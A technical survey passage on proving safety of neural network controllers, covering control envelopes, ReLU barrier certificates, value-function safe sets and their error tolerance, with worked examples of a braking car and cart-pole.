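People can also prove the environment part by hand, once, for all controllers. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) starts from a control envelope, a rule that lists the permitted actions in each state. For a car following another, the rule might always permit full braking but permit acceleration only when the gap is large enough. Differential dynamic logic is a formal system for proving statements about programs that interact with differential equations. A proof in this logic shows that any controller that obeys the envelope keeps the system inside a given invariant forever, including between the controller's decisions.

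The remaining check involves only the network, which must choose a permitted action in every state in the invariant. The envelope serves the same purpose as Zhou and Tripakis's bridge, except that a person found it. Envelopes often involve polynomials, such as the square of a speed in a braking distance, but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore replace the polynomials with piecewise linear approximations. When the verifier reports a possible counterexample, they use the exact polynomials to check whether it is real. This check is manageable because the network is linear in the region around each counterexample.

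Their main test was on aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which output advice to a pilot on whether to climb or descend and how fast. There is a separate network for each possible previous piece of advice, and each network has six layers of 45 neurons. The envelope and invariant came from an earlier proof by Jeannin and colleagues. A near collision is when two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

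For an intruder in level flight, two of the eight networks passed, the ones that take over after the advice "do not climb" or "do not descend". Each proof took about 20 minutes. The other six networks failed, each with between 5,259 and 49,428 separate regions of counterexamples. In one counterexample, the pilot has been told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, the network reverses this to a descent at the same rate, and a near collision follows six seconds later.

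Even the results for the two networks that passed are limited. Like the earlier proof, the analysis ignored the output "clear of conflict", which tells the pilot that no action is necessary. When the intruder could also climb or descend, a less thorough search found counterexamples for both networks. The system also switches to a different network when the advice changes, so it can be unsafe even if these two networks are safe.

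A separate experiment on steering an airship in wind is a good argument for verification. The network performed very well in simulation, but the verifier showed that it was unsafe in large parts of the state space, where only an unlikely pattern of gusts would expose the fault.

### Barrier functions made of ReLU neurons

A learned network that describes the candidate set is often called a neural barrier certificate, which is a type of barrier function. Much of the work on these certificates is in continuous time, where the system has no next state. The successor condition then becomes Nagumo's condition, which requires that the motion not point outwards at the boundary of the set.

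If the candidate set is h ≥ 0 for a ReLU network h, its boundary is made of flat pieces. On each piece h has a constant gradient w, and if the system moves at the rate f(x), the condition is w·f(x) ≥ 0. This condition can't be applied directly at the edges where pieces meet, because h has no gradient there. Some earlier methods assumed a value for the missing derivative, which is not rigorous. Another checked every combination of regions that meet at a point, which means 2ⁿ − 1 combinations for n regions.

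Ren, Xue and colleagues, in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2026), prove that the combinations are unnecessary. Under mild assumptions about the boundary, the set is invariant if and only if the inequality holds on each piece separately, including its edges. A violation on any piece therefore disproves invariance. Their algorithm finds a first piece by repeatedly halving a line segment between a state inside the set and one outside, then moves from each piece to its neighbours until it has covered the whole boundary.

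In tests on 24 networks trained as certificates for four systems with two to six variables, the method confirmed 17 and disproved 7. The earlier method that checks combinations could confirm only 5. Until recently, nobody had a method that could show such certificates were wrong.

Running time rises steeply with the dimension. A network with 192 neurons took 13 minutes in two dimensions, while one with only 20 took five and a half hours in six. None of these systems contains a neural controller. Adding one would make f piecewise as well, so the tool would have to divide each piece of the boundary further.

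### Training the controller so that the proof is easy

All the methods so far take the policy as given. If the proof fails because the bounds are too loose, the only option is to use a slower, more precise checker. The alternative is to train a policy that a fast checker can verify.

*Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett, 2025) puts bound propagation inside the training loop. At each training iteration, CROWN computes a box for each time step that contains every state the system can reach at that step. The box walls depend smoothly enough on the network's weights that ordinary gradient training can move them. One loss term penalizes the total volume of the boxes, which favors tight bounds. Another penalizes movement of the walls between consecutive time steps late in the run, which encourages the boxes to settle.

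In a test with a simple steered vehicle, two policies were trained with different weights on the volume term. The vehicles behaved almost identically, but the computed boxes were much tighter for the policy with the higher weight. Policies that behave alike can therefore differ in how easy they are to verify.

With the settling term, the box for step 23 was inside the box for step 22, so the vehicle can never leave the step-22 box once it is there. If the earlier boxes also avoid the obstacles, the union of all the boxes up to step 22 satisfies all three conditions, by the unrolling argument in the first section. The loss only rewards boxes that stop moving. It doesn't guarantee that one box lies inside the other, so this still has to be checked. The final box was about 5.5 units long, while the goal region was 1 unit wide, so the proof shows only that the vehicle stays near its goal.

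Boxes do not suit every system. Consider a mass with position p and velocity v, where the controller sets the force, and take the box in which both lie between −1 and 1. At the corner p = 1, v = 1 the mass is moving outwards, and no force can change its velocity instantly. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026), in *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, use this example to motivate sets with more faces. Adding the requirement that p + v also lies between −1 and 1 cuts off the bad corner. With the force −2p − 3v, we can check the upper faces by hand:

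- Where p = 1, v is at most 0, so p is not increasing.
- Where v = 1, p is between −1 and 0, so the force is between −3 and −1 and v is decreasing.
- Where p + v = 1, the sum changes at the rate v − 2p − 3v = −2, so it is decreasing.

The lower faces follow by symmetry, and the set is invariant.

For a neural controller, the method uses interval arithmetic and CROWN to bound the motion across each face of the candidate set. If every bound has the right sign, the set is invariant. The training loss penalises wrong signs, and training can stop once they are all correct. The number of faces can grow in proportion to the number of variables, which avoids the explosion in the number of boxes that comes from splitting them. The largest test had 56 state variables and modelled a line of 28 vehicles that share one policy. Setup and training took about 25 minutes.

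The method's drawback is the small size of the set it certifies. On a model of a segway with uncertain physical parameters, it took 150 seconds, compared with 2,758 seconds for an earlier method based on sampling, but the earlier method certified a set with about 100 times the volume. A small invariant still proves safety, but only for a system that starts inside it, so the start condition is likely to fail for any realistic range of initial states.

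### Where multi-step verification stands

These methods are hard to rank because almost no two have been tested on the same problem. Marzari and colleagues' survey of July 2026 finds no standard benchmarks for verification over many steps, whereas an annual competition compares tools for checking single decisions on shared problems. They name scalability as the main obstacle, and the cases above support this. Zhou and Tripakis handled over 2,000 neurons but only two state variables, while Harapanahalli and Coogan handled 56 variables by giving up most of the set's volume.

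The methods also assume a memoryless policy, which acts only on the current state. A recurrent network carries a hidden state from one step to the next, so an invariant would have to describe this hidden state along with the position and speed. According to the survey, the usual over-approximations then include hidden states that no real history could produce. A verifier may report a counterexample that depends on one of these, and there is no general way yet to tell such false alarms from real failures.

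## A braking car: how a safety value function defines the set, and what errors do to it

Most methods in the previous section got their candidate set from labelled states or a user-supplied shape. A safety value function defines the set more directly. It scores each state by the worst moment ahead under the policy, and the states with nothing unsafe ahead form the largest possible invariant. For realistic systems, however, the function is usually a neural network that only approximates the true values. Even a small error can then make the set violate the successor condition, including when every state in the set is safe.

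### The car and its value function

The car in this section is an invented example, small enough to work out by hand. It is at distance d from a wall, drives towards it at speed v, and always brakes as hard as it can. In each time step it moves v units closer and then loses one unit of speed, until it stops:

d′ = d − v
v′ = max(v − 1, 0).

The speed is a whole number, and the distance can be any number. A state is unsafe if d is below 0, because the car is then inside the wall. Stopping with the bumper against the wall, at d = 0, counts as safe.

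From a distance of 10 and a speed of 4, written (10, 4), the car passes through (6, 3), (3, 2) and (1, 1) and stops at (0, 0), just touching the wall. From (9, 4) it passes through (5, 3), (2, 2) and (0, 1) and ends at (−1, 0), past the wall. The state (9, 4) is therefore doomed, meaning the car has not crashed yet but will under this policy.

The constraint function h measures how bad a single state is. It is at most 0 where the state is safe and above 0 where it is unsafe. For the car, h = −d. The safety value function V^π is the largest value that h takes from a state onwards:

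V^π(x) = max{h(x₀), h(x₁), h(x₂), ...}, where x₀ = x and xₜ₊₁ = f_π(xₜ).

The policy stays safe forever from x if and only if this maximum, V^π(x), is at most 0.

The car never moves away from the wall, so its worst moment is when it stops. Until then it covers v + (v − 1) + ... + 1 = v(v + 1)/2 units, which gives

V^π(d, v) = v(v + 1)/2 − d.

This is the stopping distance minus the available distance. It is 0 at (10, 4), 1 at (9, 4), and −2 at (12, 4), where the car stops with two units to spare.

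The idea comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that computes such functions in continuous time by solving a partial differential equation, usually on a grid of states. The grid soon becomes too large as state variables are added. *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (Serlin and colleagues, 2023) puts the practical limit at about five, which is why researchers turned to neural networks. *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses the discrete-time definition above.

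### Why the zero level set meets two of the conditions

The zero level set of V^π consists of the states where V^π is at most 0. For the car, these are the states with d ≥ v(v + 1)/2, where there is enough room to stop. Yang and colleagues prove that for any system and policy the zero level set meets two of the three conditions:

- The exclusion condition: h(x) is one of the numbers in the maximum, so h(x) ≤ V^π(x) ≤ 0 and x is safe.
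- The successor condition: the run from f_π(x) is the run from x without its first state. Leaving a number out cannot raise a maximum, so V^π(f_π(x)) ≤ V^π(x) ≤ 0.

This proof holds for any policy, though a bad policy has a small or empty zero level set. So et al. prove the continuous-time version for arbitrary policies and use it to improve them. They learn the value function of an existing policy, use it to filter that policy's actions, and then repeat the process with the filtered policy. If the value function is exact, the filtered policy keeps the system safe from at least as many states as the unfiltered policy does. In a test with a mass pushed by a limited force, the level set covered almost all of the largest control invariant set after two rounds.

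The start condition needs a separate check because the proof doesn't use the initial states. Suppose the car may start at any speed up to 4 and any distance of at least 12. The largest value among these states is −2, so the condition holds. If the car may also start at a distance of 9, the condition fails at (9, 4). With the true value function, such a failure proves that the system is unsafe, because the zero level set contains every state from which the policy stays safe, but with an approximate function, the failure may only mean that the approximation is poor.

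Yang and colleagues leave out the start condition and advise using a controller only inside its "feasible region", which they define as a set of states from which the policy stays safe forever. They then state that a set qualifies if and only if it meets the exclusion and successor conditions, but these conditions are sufficient, not necessary. The set containing only (10, 4) fits their definition because the car stays safe from there, but it fails the successor condition because the next state, (6, 3), is outside the set. The mistake does not affect their method, which relies on the conditions being sufficient. However, the difference between a set of safe states and a set that the system never leaves matters once the values contain errors.

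### A recursion for computing the values

The definition of V^π involves an infinite run, so nobody can evaluate it directly for a general system. A recursion reduces it to single steps. The worst moment is either now or later, so

V^π(x) = max{h(x), V^π(f_π(x))}.

One way to solve this is to start with h as the guess and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round accounts for one more time step. At (9, 4), the guesses are −9, −5, −2, 0 and then 1, so the state looks safe until the fourth round, which is the first to include the crash. With a neural network, a training algorithm samples states at random and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference between the two sides of the equation.

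The recursion has other solutions besides the correct one. If the car is parked at a distance of 3, its next state is the same, so the recursion becomes V = max{−3, V}, which holds for every V ≥ −3. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* that a constant function beyond the range of h is always a solution, so repeated updates reach the correct solution only from a suitable first guess.

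A false solution can only be too pessimistic. Any exact solution W satisfies W(x) ≥ h(x) and W(x) ≥ W(f_π(x)). Applying these inequalities along the run shows that W(x) is at least as large as every future value of h, and therefore at least V^π(x). The zero level set of a false solution still meets the exclusion and successor conditions, but it may be empty and therefore useless, as it is when W is a positive constant.

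### How small errors break the successor condition

Along the run from (10, 4), the value is the same at every state:

| State | (10, 4) | (6, 3) | (3, 2) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | −10 | −6 | −3 | −1 | 0 |
| V^π | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This follows from the recursion, because V^π(x) equals V^π(f_π(x)) as long as the worst moment is still ahead. The value therefore cannot fall before that moment, and on this car it does not fall afterwards either.

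The successor condition therefore holds with no slack. Suppose a learned function is 0.1 too low at (10, 4) and 0.1 too high at (6, 3). The learned values are −0.1 and 0.1, so the first state is in the zero level set and the next one is not. The successor condition fails, although the car is safe in both states.

A stricter threshold doesn't help. The value is −2 throughout the run from (12, 4), so the same two errors there would break the condition for a threshold of −2.1. Because the distance can be any number, every threshold has a run like this.

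For a general system, suppose the learned function V̂ differs from V^π by at most ε at every state. This ε is the uniform error. If V̂(x) ≤ −ε, then V^π(x) ≤ 0, and the policy stays safe forever from x. Lowering the threshold from 0 to −ε thus removes every doomed state. For the next state we get

V̂(f_π(x)) ≤ V^π(f_π(x)) + ε ≤ V^π(x) + ε ≤ V̂(x) + 2ε.

The outer steps each use the error bound once, and the middle step uses the fact that V^π never increases along a run. If V̂(x) = −ε, the successor of x can have a learned value as high as ε, which is 2ε above the threshold. The car reaches this limit when ε = 0.1, because the state (10, 4) has a learned value of −0.1 and its successor has a learned value of 0.1. So the set where V̂ ≤ −ε contains only safe states but need not be an invariant.

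With a proven bound ε on the error in V̂, safety can be shown even though the learned set is not invariant. The set where V̂ ≤ −ε lies inside the true zero level set, which the system cannot leave, so it is enough to check that the initial states have learned values of at most −ε. In practice, however, a verifier that checks the learned set for closure will reject it, and a shield that only allows moves within the set will raise a false alarm at (10, 4).

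The harder problem is to get ε at all, since it compares the network with a function that nobody knows. Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, show how to do this over a finite horizon. They work in continuous time, with a controller acting against a disturbance. A satisfiability solver proves that the network's error at the final time T is nowhere above ε₁, and that the two sides of the differential equation differ by at most ε₂ everywhere. The error at an earlier time t is then at most

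ε₁ + ε₂(T − t).

Any counterexamples go back into training, as in the loops of the previous section. Once none are left, the true set has proven inner and outer limits. But the bound grows with the time remaining, because a small mismatch at each moment can add up over the run, so over an infinite horizon it gives no limit.

### Making room for the error

If V^π dropped by at least 2ε at every step, the calculation above would give V̂(f_π(x)) ≤ V̂(x), and every level set of V̂ would meet the successor condition despite the errors. The drop is needed only at states in the set whose learned value is less than 2ε below the threshold, since the others have successors in the set anyway.

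V^π cannot provide this drop, because it stays constant until the worst moment arrives. One can instead look for a barrier function, which only has to satisfy certain inequalities and doesn't have to equal the worst future value of h. For the car,

B(d, v) = 0.6v(v + 1) − d

is a suitable choice. It treats the stopping distance as 20% longer than it really is. In each step B falls by 0.2v, so it falls by at least 0.2 while the car is moving. Suppose a network approximates B to within 0.1 everywhere, and take the set where the network's output is at most −0.1. From any such state with the car moving, the output at the next state is no higher, so the successor condition holds. A parked car stays in the same state, where the output is the same. The exclusion condition holds because B ≤ 0 implies that d is at least 0. The price is a smaller set: at speed 4, the car needs a distance of about 12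 instead of 10.

Some published barrier conditions have slack of this kind, but not at the edge of the set, where the car needs it. The condition So and colleagues use lets the function rise while the state is well inside the set, but the allowed rise shrinks to zero at the edge. They prove that V^π satisfies this condition exactly, and warn that a learned version supports no safety claim until someone has verified it.

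Lack of slack can also affect the checker. Yang and colleagues use a mixed-integer solver, which cannot handle strict inequalities, so it looks for a state with V̂(x) ≤ 0 and V̂(f_π(x)) ≥ 0. It can therefore return a state where both values are exactly 0, which isn't a real counterexample. They say such ties are rare and that shrinking the set slightly usually avoids them. For the car, however, every state on the edge of the true zero level set is a tie, and the same holds at the new edge if we lower the threshold, so the checker would reject the true value function.

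### Why an exact check does not depend on accuracy

The opposite worry is that a learned function might be so wrong that its level set contains doomed states. A complete check of the exclusion and successor conditions always catches this, by the induction in the first section. The run from a doomed state in the set eventually reaches a first unsafe state. If every state up to and including that one is in the set, the exclusion condition fails at the unsafe state. Otherwise, the successor condition fails at the last state before the run leaves the set.

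The failure can occur later than the doomed state where we started. Suppose a network gives (9, 4) the value −0.2, (5, 3) the value −0.1, and (2, 2) the value 0.3. The step from (9, 4) to (5, 3) looks fine, but the counterexample is at (5, 3). A test that checks only the step from (9, 4) would miss it.

So if a sound verifier proves both conditions for all states, the set contains no doomed state, however inaccurate the function is. Consider the crude guess V̂ = v² − d. At speed 20 it is 190 units too high, because it assumes a stopping distance of 400 instead of the true 210. Its zero level set still satisfies both conditions. Every state with d ≥ v² has d ≥ 0, and each step of a moving car changes the guess by 1 − v, which is never positive. The earlier function, with errors of only 0.1, does not satisfy both conditions.

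Errors in the value function cannot make an unsafe set pass verification, but they can make the result less useful. The crude guess requires much more distance than necessary at high speeds, and a function with errors in certain places may fail verification.

This is also why Yang and colleagues verify the two conditions instead of the recursion. The recursion is an equation, and a neural network will almost never satisfy it exactly at every state. The conditions are inequalities that depend only on which side of the threshold each value is on, so a network can satisfy them without solving the recursion.

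### What discounting does to the set

The false solutions of the recursion are a nuisance for training, especially for reinforcement learning methods that start from an arbitrary network and update it little by little. In *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019) remove them with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

V(x) = (1 − γ)h(x) + γ max{h(x), V(f_π(x))}.

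For the car parked at a distance of 3, this becomes V = −3(1 − γ) + γ max{−3, V}, and −3 is now the only solution. More generally, if two guesses differ by at most 1 at every state, one update brings them to within γ of each other. An update with this property is called a contraction, and repeating it leads to the same solution from any first guess. Without the discount, an update never moves the guesses further apart, but it may not bring them closer together.

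The discounted equation has a different solution from the original one, and the difference makes states look safer than they are. This table gives the exact solutions, with no learning error, along the run from the doomed state (9, 4).

| State | h | True value | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 4) | −9 | 1 | −0.856 | 0.801 |
| (5, 3) | −5 | 1 | 0.049 | 0.900 |
| (2, 2) | −2 | 1 | 0.610 | 0.960 |
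| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.990 |
| (−1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The values in the column for γ = 0.9 are calculated from the bottom up. The crashed car stays where it is, so its value is 1. One step earlier, the value is 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The three values before that are 0.1 × (−2) + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.61, 0.1 × (−5) + 0.9 × 0.61 = 0.049, and 0.1 × (−9) + 0.9 × 0.049 = −0.856. The zero level set therefore contains (9, 4), from which the car will crash, and the successor condition fails on the first step.

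The calculation shows where the error comes from. The value at (9, 4) is a weighted average of h along the run, in which the crash has a weight of only 0.656. The earlier states have weights of about 0.1 or less, but their distances are large enough to outweigh a crash of depth 1. In general, the discounted value is

max over t of (1 − γ)[h(x₀) + γh(x₁) + ... + γᵗ⁻¹h(xₜ₋₁)] + γᵗh(xₜ),

where the weights for each t add up to 1. So and colleagues derive a continuous-time formula of the same form. It partly answers an objection in *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that the discount is an ad hoc addition with no objective for whole runs behind it. There is such an objective, but it isn't the safety objective.

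An average can never exceed the largest of its numbers, so the discounted value is never above V^π. Its zero level set therefore contains every state that is safe forever, and may also contain some that later become unsafe. Yang and colleagues conclude that the zero level set of V^π is the largest valid set, so any set that contains states outside it is invalid. Choosing t = 0 in the formula gives h(x), so the discounted value is at least h(x) and its zero level set never contains an unsafe state. If that set is invalid, it is always because the successor condition fails.

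Lowering the threshold can remove the states from which a crash is unavoidable, but it cannot keep every run inside the set. With γ = 0.9 and speeds up to 4, a threshold of −1.856 is just low enough to leave only safe states. The car can still leave this set by moving from (10, 4) to (6, 3), whose value of −0.951 is above the threshold. While the car is moving, each discounted value is an average of the next value and a lower number, so the values rise along every run. Starting the car one unit further from the wall lowers all the values on its run by 1. For any threshold, some starting position therefore gives a run that begins inside the set and leaves it, so no level set of the exact discounted solution is an invariant for this car.

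With γ = 0.99, the value at (9, 4) is 0.80, and the zero level set correctly excludes it. But the problem returns at higher speeds. The state (35, 8) is one unit short of the stopping distance, yet its discounted value is −0.18, so the set includes it. Its successor (27, 7) has a value of +0.17 and is excluded. For every γ below 1, there is some speed at which the set includes a state from which the car can't stop in time.

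Moving γ closer to 1 also makes learning harder. Shrinking the difference between two guesses to a tenth of its size takes 22 updates at γ = 0.9 and 230 at γ = 0.99. Errors in the equation also have a larger effect. If its two sides differ by at most r at every state, the network can be up to r/(1 − γ) away from the solution, which is 100r at γ = 0.99. A common compromise is to start with a smaller γ and raise it during training, as So and colleagues do. This helps the network avoid the constant solutions, but the final network still needs to be checked.

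### Other ways to get a unique solution

Akametalu and colleagues add a constant L to each future h, large enough to make all the values positive, then multiply by γᵗ, subtract L and take the maximum. Later moments then matter less, as intended. They considered discounting h directly, which may seem simpler, but rejected it because safe states have negative h. Multiplying a negative number by γᵗ brings it closer to 0, so a safe state would look worse the further away in time it was. The update with L is a contraction, but the resulting set is again only an approximation.

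El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, return to the plain product. Their argument is that multiplying by a positive number never changes a sign, and the sign is what defines the set. For a fixed policy in discrete time, and with the signs used here, their approach amounts to

W(x) = max{h(x), γW(f_π(x))}.

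This update is a contraction, and W is positive exactly at the doomed and unsafe states. For example, W is 0.656 at (9, 4) with γ = 0.9. El-Hajj and colleagues report that their zero level sets agree closely with those that conventional solvers compute.

Over an infinite horizon, however, W keeps the exact sign but loses the margin. If the car is parked at a distance of 3, the products are −3, −2.7, −2.43 and so on. They approach 0 without reaching it, so W is their limit, 0. W is also 0 at every other state that is safe forever, however far from the wall the car stops. Any positive learning error therefore excludes a safe state, and a threshold below 0 leaves the set empty. The values of doomed states also shrink as the time to the crash grows. At speed 20, a car that will end up one unit inside the wall has a value of only 0.12, so a network would have to be very accurate to get these signs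 right.

In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) change how far ahead each update looks by drawing a random number of steps n. The update takes the largest h over those steps and, with probability δⁿ, also includes the network's current estimate for the final state. Any δ below 1 makes the update a contraction. A separate parameter λ sets the average number of steps, 1/(1 − λ), and the solution approaches V^π as λ approaches 1. Stability and accuracy therefore no longer depend on the same parameter. For λ below 1, they prove that the solution is at most V^π, so any remaining bias is still on the unsafe side.

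They tested this on a simulated humanoid robot with 37 joints that had to keep its balance on flat ground, cross rough terrain, or avoid moving obstacles. The table gives the share of states that the learned function classified as safe even though the robot broke a limit later in the run or had already broken one.

| Method | Flat ground | Rough terrain | Obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted, γ raised from 0.9 to 0.99 | 49.3% | 59.7% | 60.5% |
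| One step ahead, no discount | 47.4% | 60.2% | 59.6% |
| 100 steps ahead on average | 0.2% | 6.5% | 6.1% |

Removing the discount made almost no difference here. Looking further ahead helped, because a one-step method carries information about a crash back only one step per round of updates, which is why (9, 4) needed four rounds before its value turned positive. On the real robot, the longer horizon still gave false-pass rates of 20% on flat ground and 31% with obstacles, compared with 45% and 72% for the discounted method. Chen and colleagues labelled the states from runs of finite length, so some labels may be wrong.

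A false-pass rate of 0.2% is low enough for an early warning but too high for a proof. If the run from even one of those states does reach an unsafe state, the level set fails the exclusion or successor condition somewhere along that run. Later sections cover statistical corrections for such errors and retraining on the counterexamples. A more basic problem is that many value functions in reinforcement learning are trained on rewards and do not estimate the worst future value of h.

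## Cart-pole: using a value function trained on rewards

Most value functions in reinforcement learning predict the sum of the rewards a policy will receive at each future step, with later rewards counting for less, rather than the worst future value of h. Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions*, choose the rewards so that this kind of value function also defines a safe set. In theory, the set can remain valid despite large errors in the values, but the theory requires something that a neural network cannot provide. In their cart-pole experiment, three of the five kinds of network produced sets that were far from valid.

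### Two groups of values

The reward is 1 for a step that ends in a safe state and 0 for a step that ends in an unsafe state, which also ends the run. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ. High values now indicate safe states and low values indicate dangerous ones, the opposite of the previous section.

Tan and colleagues study the optimal value function V*, which is the largest discounted sum that any controller can achieve from each state. Call a state recoverable if some controller can stay safe from there forever. A doomed state, here, is one that is not yet unsafe but from which every controller eventually fails. From a recoverable state, the best controller collects a reward of 1 forever, so

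V* = 1 + γ + γ² + ... = 1/(1 − γ),

which is 100 at γ = 0.99.

From a doomed state, the rewards stop. If the best controller can delay the failure until step k, the paper gives the value as

V* = 1 + γ + ... + γᵏ⁻¹ = (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ).

Under the reward rule above, this formula counts one reward too many. Step k ends in an unsafe state and gives no reward, so there are only k − 1 rewards. The formula would be right if each reward depended on the state before the step, as the paper's introduction describes. The error is harmless because it overstates the values of doomed states, so the true gap between their values and those of recoverable states is larger than the formula implies.

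Now suppose that every doomed state fails within H steps. All doomed and unsafe states then have values of at most (1 − γᴴ)/(1 − γ), while all recoverable states have a value of exactly 1/(1 − γ). The gap between these values is γᴴ/(1 − γ) wide, and any threshold R inside it separates the two groups.

The braking car shows how abrupt the change is. At (10, 4) the car stops just in time, so its value is 100. At (9, 4) it passes through three more safe states and then crashes, so its value is 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 = 2.97. By contrast, the worst-case values of the two states differ by only 1.

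### How much error the gap tolerates

Suppose a learned function V is within ε of V* at every state, and ε is less than half the gap:

ε < γᴴ/(2(1 − γ)).

Put the threshold R in the middle of the gap, at (1 − γᴴ/2)/(1 − γ). For a recoverable state, V is at least 1/(1 − γ) − ε, which is above R. For a doomed or unsafe state, V is at most (1 − γᴴ)/(1 − γ) + ε, which is below R. So the states with V ≥ R are exactly the recoverable ones, despite the errors. They include no unsafe state, and from each of them some action leads to another recoverable state, so they form the largest control invariant set. (The start condition still needs its own check.)

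The braking car's worst-case value had no such tolerance, because for every threshold there was a run whose values were exactly equal to it. The reward-based values are also constant along a safe run, but they stay at 100, and the threshold can be far below that.

The tolerance depends heavily on H. These are the numbers for γ = 0.99:

| H | Highest value of a doomed state | Gap | Tolerated error |
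|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 90.4 | 45.2 |
| 100 | 63.4 | 36.6 | 18.3 |
| 500 | 99.3 | 0.66 | 0.33 |

A run that fails after 500 steps earns almost as much discounted reward as one that never fails, so slow failures leave only a small gap between the values of safe and unsafe states. For the braking car, H is the top speed, because a doomed car at speed v crashes within v steps.

The paper's example for H = 10 gives the wrong formula and the wrong value for the tolerance. It prints (1 − γᴴ)/(2(1 − γ)), where the theorem has γᴴ instead of 1 − γᴴ, and evaluates this as about 47. The printed formula comes to 4.8 and the theorem's to 45.2. An error of 47 would be too large. With the paper's threshold of 53, a doomed state with a true value of 9.6 could have a learned value of 56 and pass.

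A larger γ widens the gap. With γ = 0.999 and H = 500, the tolerated error is 303 on a scale of 1,000, compared with 0.33 on a scale of 100 with γ = 0.99. A larger γ also slows training, as it does with worst-case values.

### Why a neural network cannot meet the condition

The theorem is correct, but no ordinary neural network can satisfy its assumption on a system like the cart-pole. Its output varies continuously with the state, while V* jumps at the edge of the recoverable set. Any point on that edge is arbitrarily close to both recoverable states, whose value is 1/(1 − γ), and doomed or unsafe states, whose values are at most (1 − γᴴ)/(1 − γ). A continuous function has nearly the same output at all of these states, so its error must be at least half the gap between the two values for one group or the other, but the theorem requires an error of less than half the gap everywhere.

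Tan and colleagues write that, in theory, a sufficiently expressive network trained for long enough converges uniformly to V*. However, the network cannot converge uniformly across a jump in V*.

The jump would disappear if the time to failure grew without limit near the edge, but then H would be infinite. An invented example is the system x′ = 2x + a, where the action a lies between −1 and 1 and any x above 2 or below −2 is unsafe. States between −1 and 1 are recoverable. From 1.001, the best action is −1, and the excess over 1 doubles at every step, so failure takes 10 steps. Starting closer to 1 delays failure further, without limit. V* therefore climbs towards 1/(1 − γ) in steps that shrink near the edge, leaving no gap for a threshold. Tan and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that H is finite in many robot simulators, so the jump is probably the more common obstacle.

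The theorem does work when the states are separate points. If the car's distance is also a whole number, no state lies between (9, 4) and (10, 4), so a network's output can rise from 3 to 100 between them. For real-valued states, a network can be accurate everywhere except in a thin band around the edge. Its level set may then be nearly or even exactly right, since the set depends only on which side of the threshold each output falls, but the theorem cannot be used to prove that it is exactly right. The edge of the learned set lies in this band, where small errors can break the successor condition much as they did for the braking car.

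### What training measures

Even where the theorem applies, nobody can measure ε during training, because measuring it requires knowing V*. Training instead measures the temporal-difference error, which is the mismatch between the network's value for a state and the value implied by the next step. The implied value is 1 + γV(x′) if the next state x′ is safe and 0 if it is unsafe. As Yang and colleagues describe for worst-case values, network methods compute such a mismatch on randomly sampled states. The average mismatch can therefore be small even if the mismatch is large in a small region.

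As with discounted worst-case values, a proof that the mismatch is at most r at every state would show that ε is at most r/(1 − γ), because the error at a state is at most r plus γ times the largest error at the states that can follow it.

A network can easily have an error close to this limit. If it outputs 60 at every recoverable state, the value computed from the next step is 1 + 0.99 × 60 = 60.4, so the mismatch is only 0.4, while the true error is 40.

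For this bound to bring ε within the theorem's tolerance, r must be below γᴴ/2 at every state, because the factor 1/(1 − γ) cancels. At γ = 0.99, this limit is 0.45 for H = 10, 0.18 for H = 100 and 0.0033 for H = 500.

The network's values are easier to get right at doomed states than at recoverable ones. A doomed state is at most H steps from the end of its run, where the value is known, so the error can build up only over those steps. That error is at most r(1 − γᴴ)/(1 − γ), or 9.6r for H = 10. With a threshold of 50, a proven r of 4 would keep every doomed state out of the set. But some recoverable states might be left out too, so the set might still fail the successor condition. The proven r also would not limit the network's output at unsafe states, because runs stop there and training never uses that output.

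### The cart-pole experiment

In the cart-pole task, a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. A state is unsafe if the cart is 2.4 or more units from the centre of the track or the pole leans by 12° or more.

Tan and colleagues trained a deep Q-network on this task for two million steps. For each action a, such a network outputs Q(x, a), its prediction of the total reward from taking a now and acting optimally afterwards. The learned V(x) is the larger of the two outputs. They set γ to 0.99 and R to 50, and tested three changes to ordinary training:

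- Bounding: a final layer keeps the value between 0 and 100, the range of V*.
- Supervision: extra training on sampled unsafe states, where the correct value is 0.
- Exploration: a wider variety of starting states.

In each of five settings, they trained five networks, each from a different random seed. One setting used exploration alone, one added bounding, one added supervision, and one added both. The fifth used bounding and supervision without exploration.

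They scored each learned set on coverage and validity, both estimated by sampling states. Coverage is the share of sampled states in the set. Validity is the share of sampled states at which the exclusion condition and a version of the successor condition both hold. The table gives averages for three settings, all with exploration. The score is the number of steps, up to 500, for which the network's preferred actions kept the pole up. The last column is explained below the table.

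| Setting | Score | Mean temporal-difference error | Validity | Coverage | Filtered run length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 493 | 2.43 | 0.476 | 0.767 | 9.4 steps |
| Bounding | 500 | 2.09 | 0.752 | 0.477 | 21.3 steps |
| Supervision | 465 | 0.96 | 0.603 | 0.595 | 21.3 steps |

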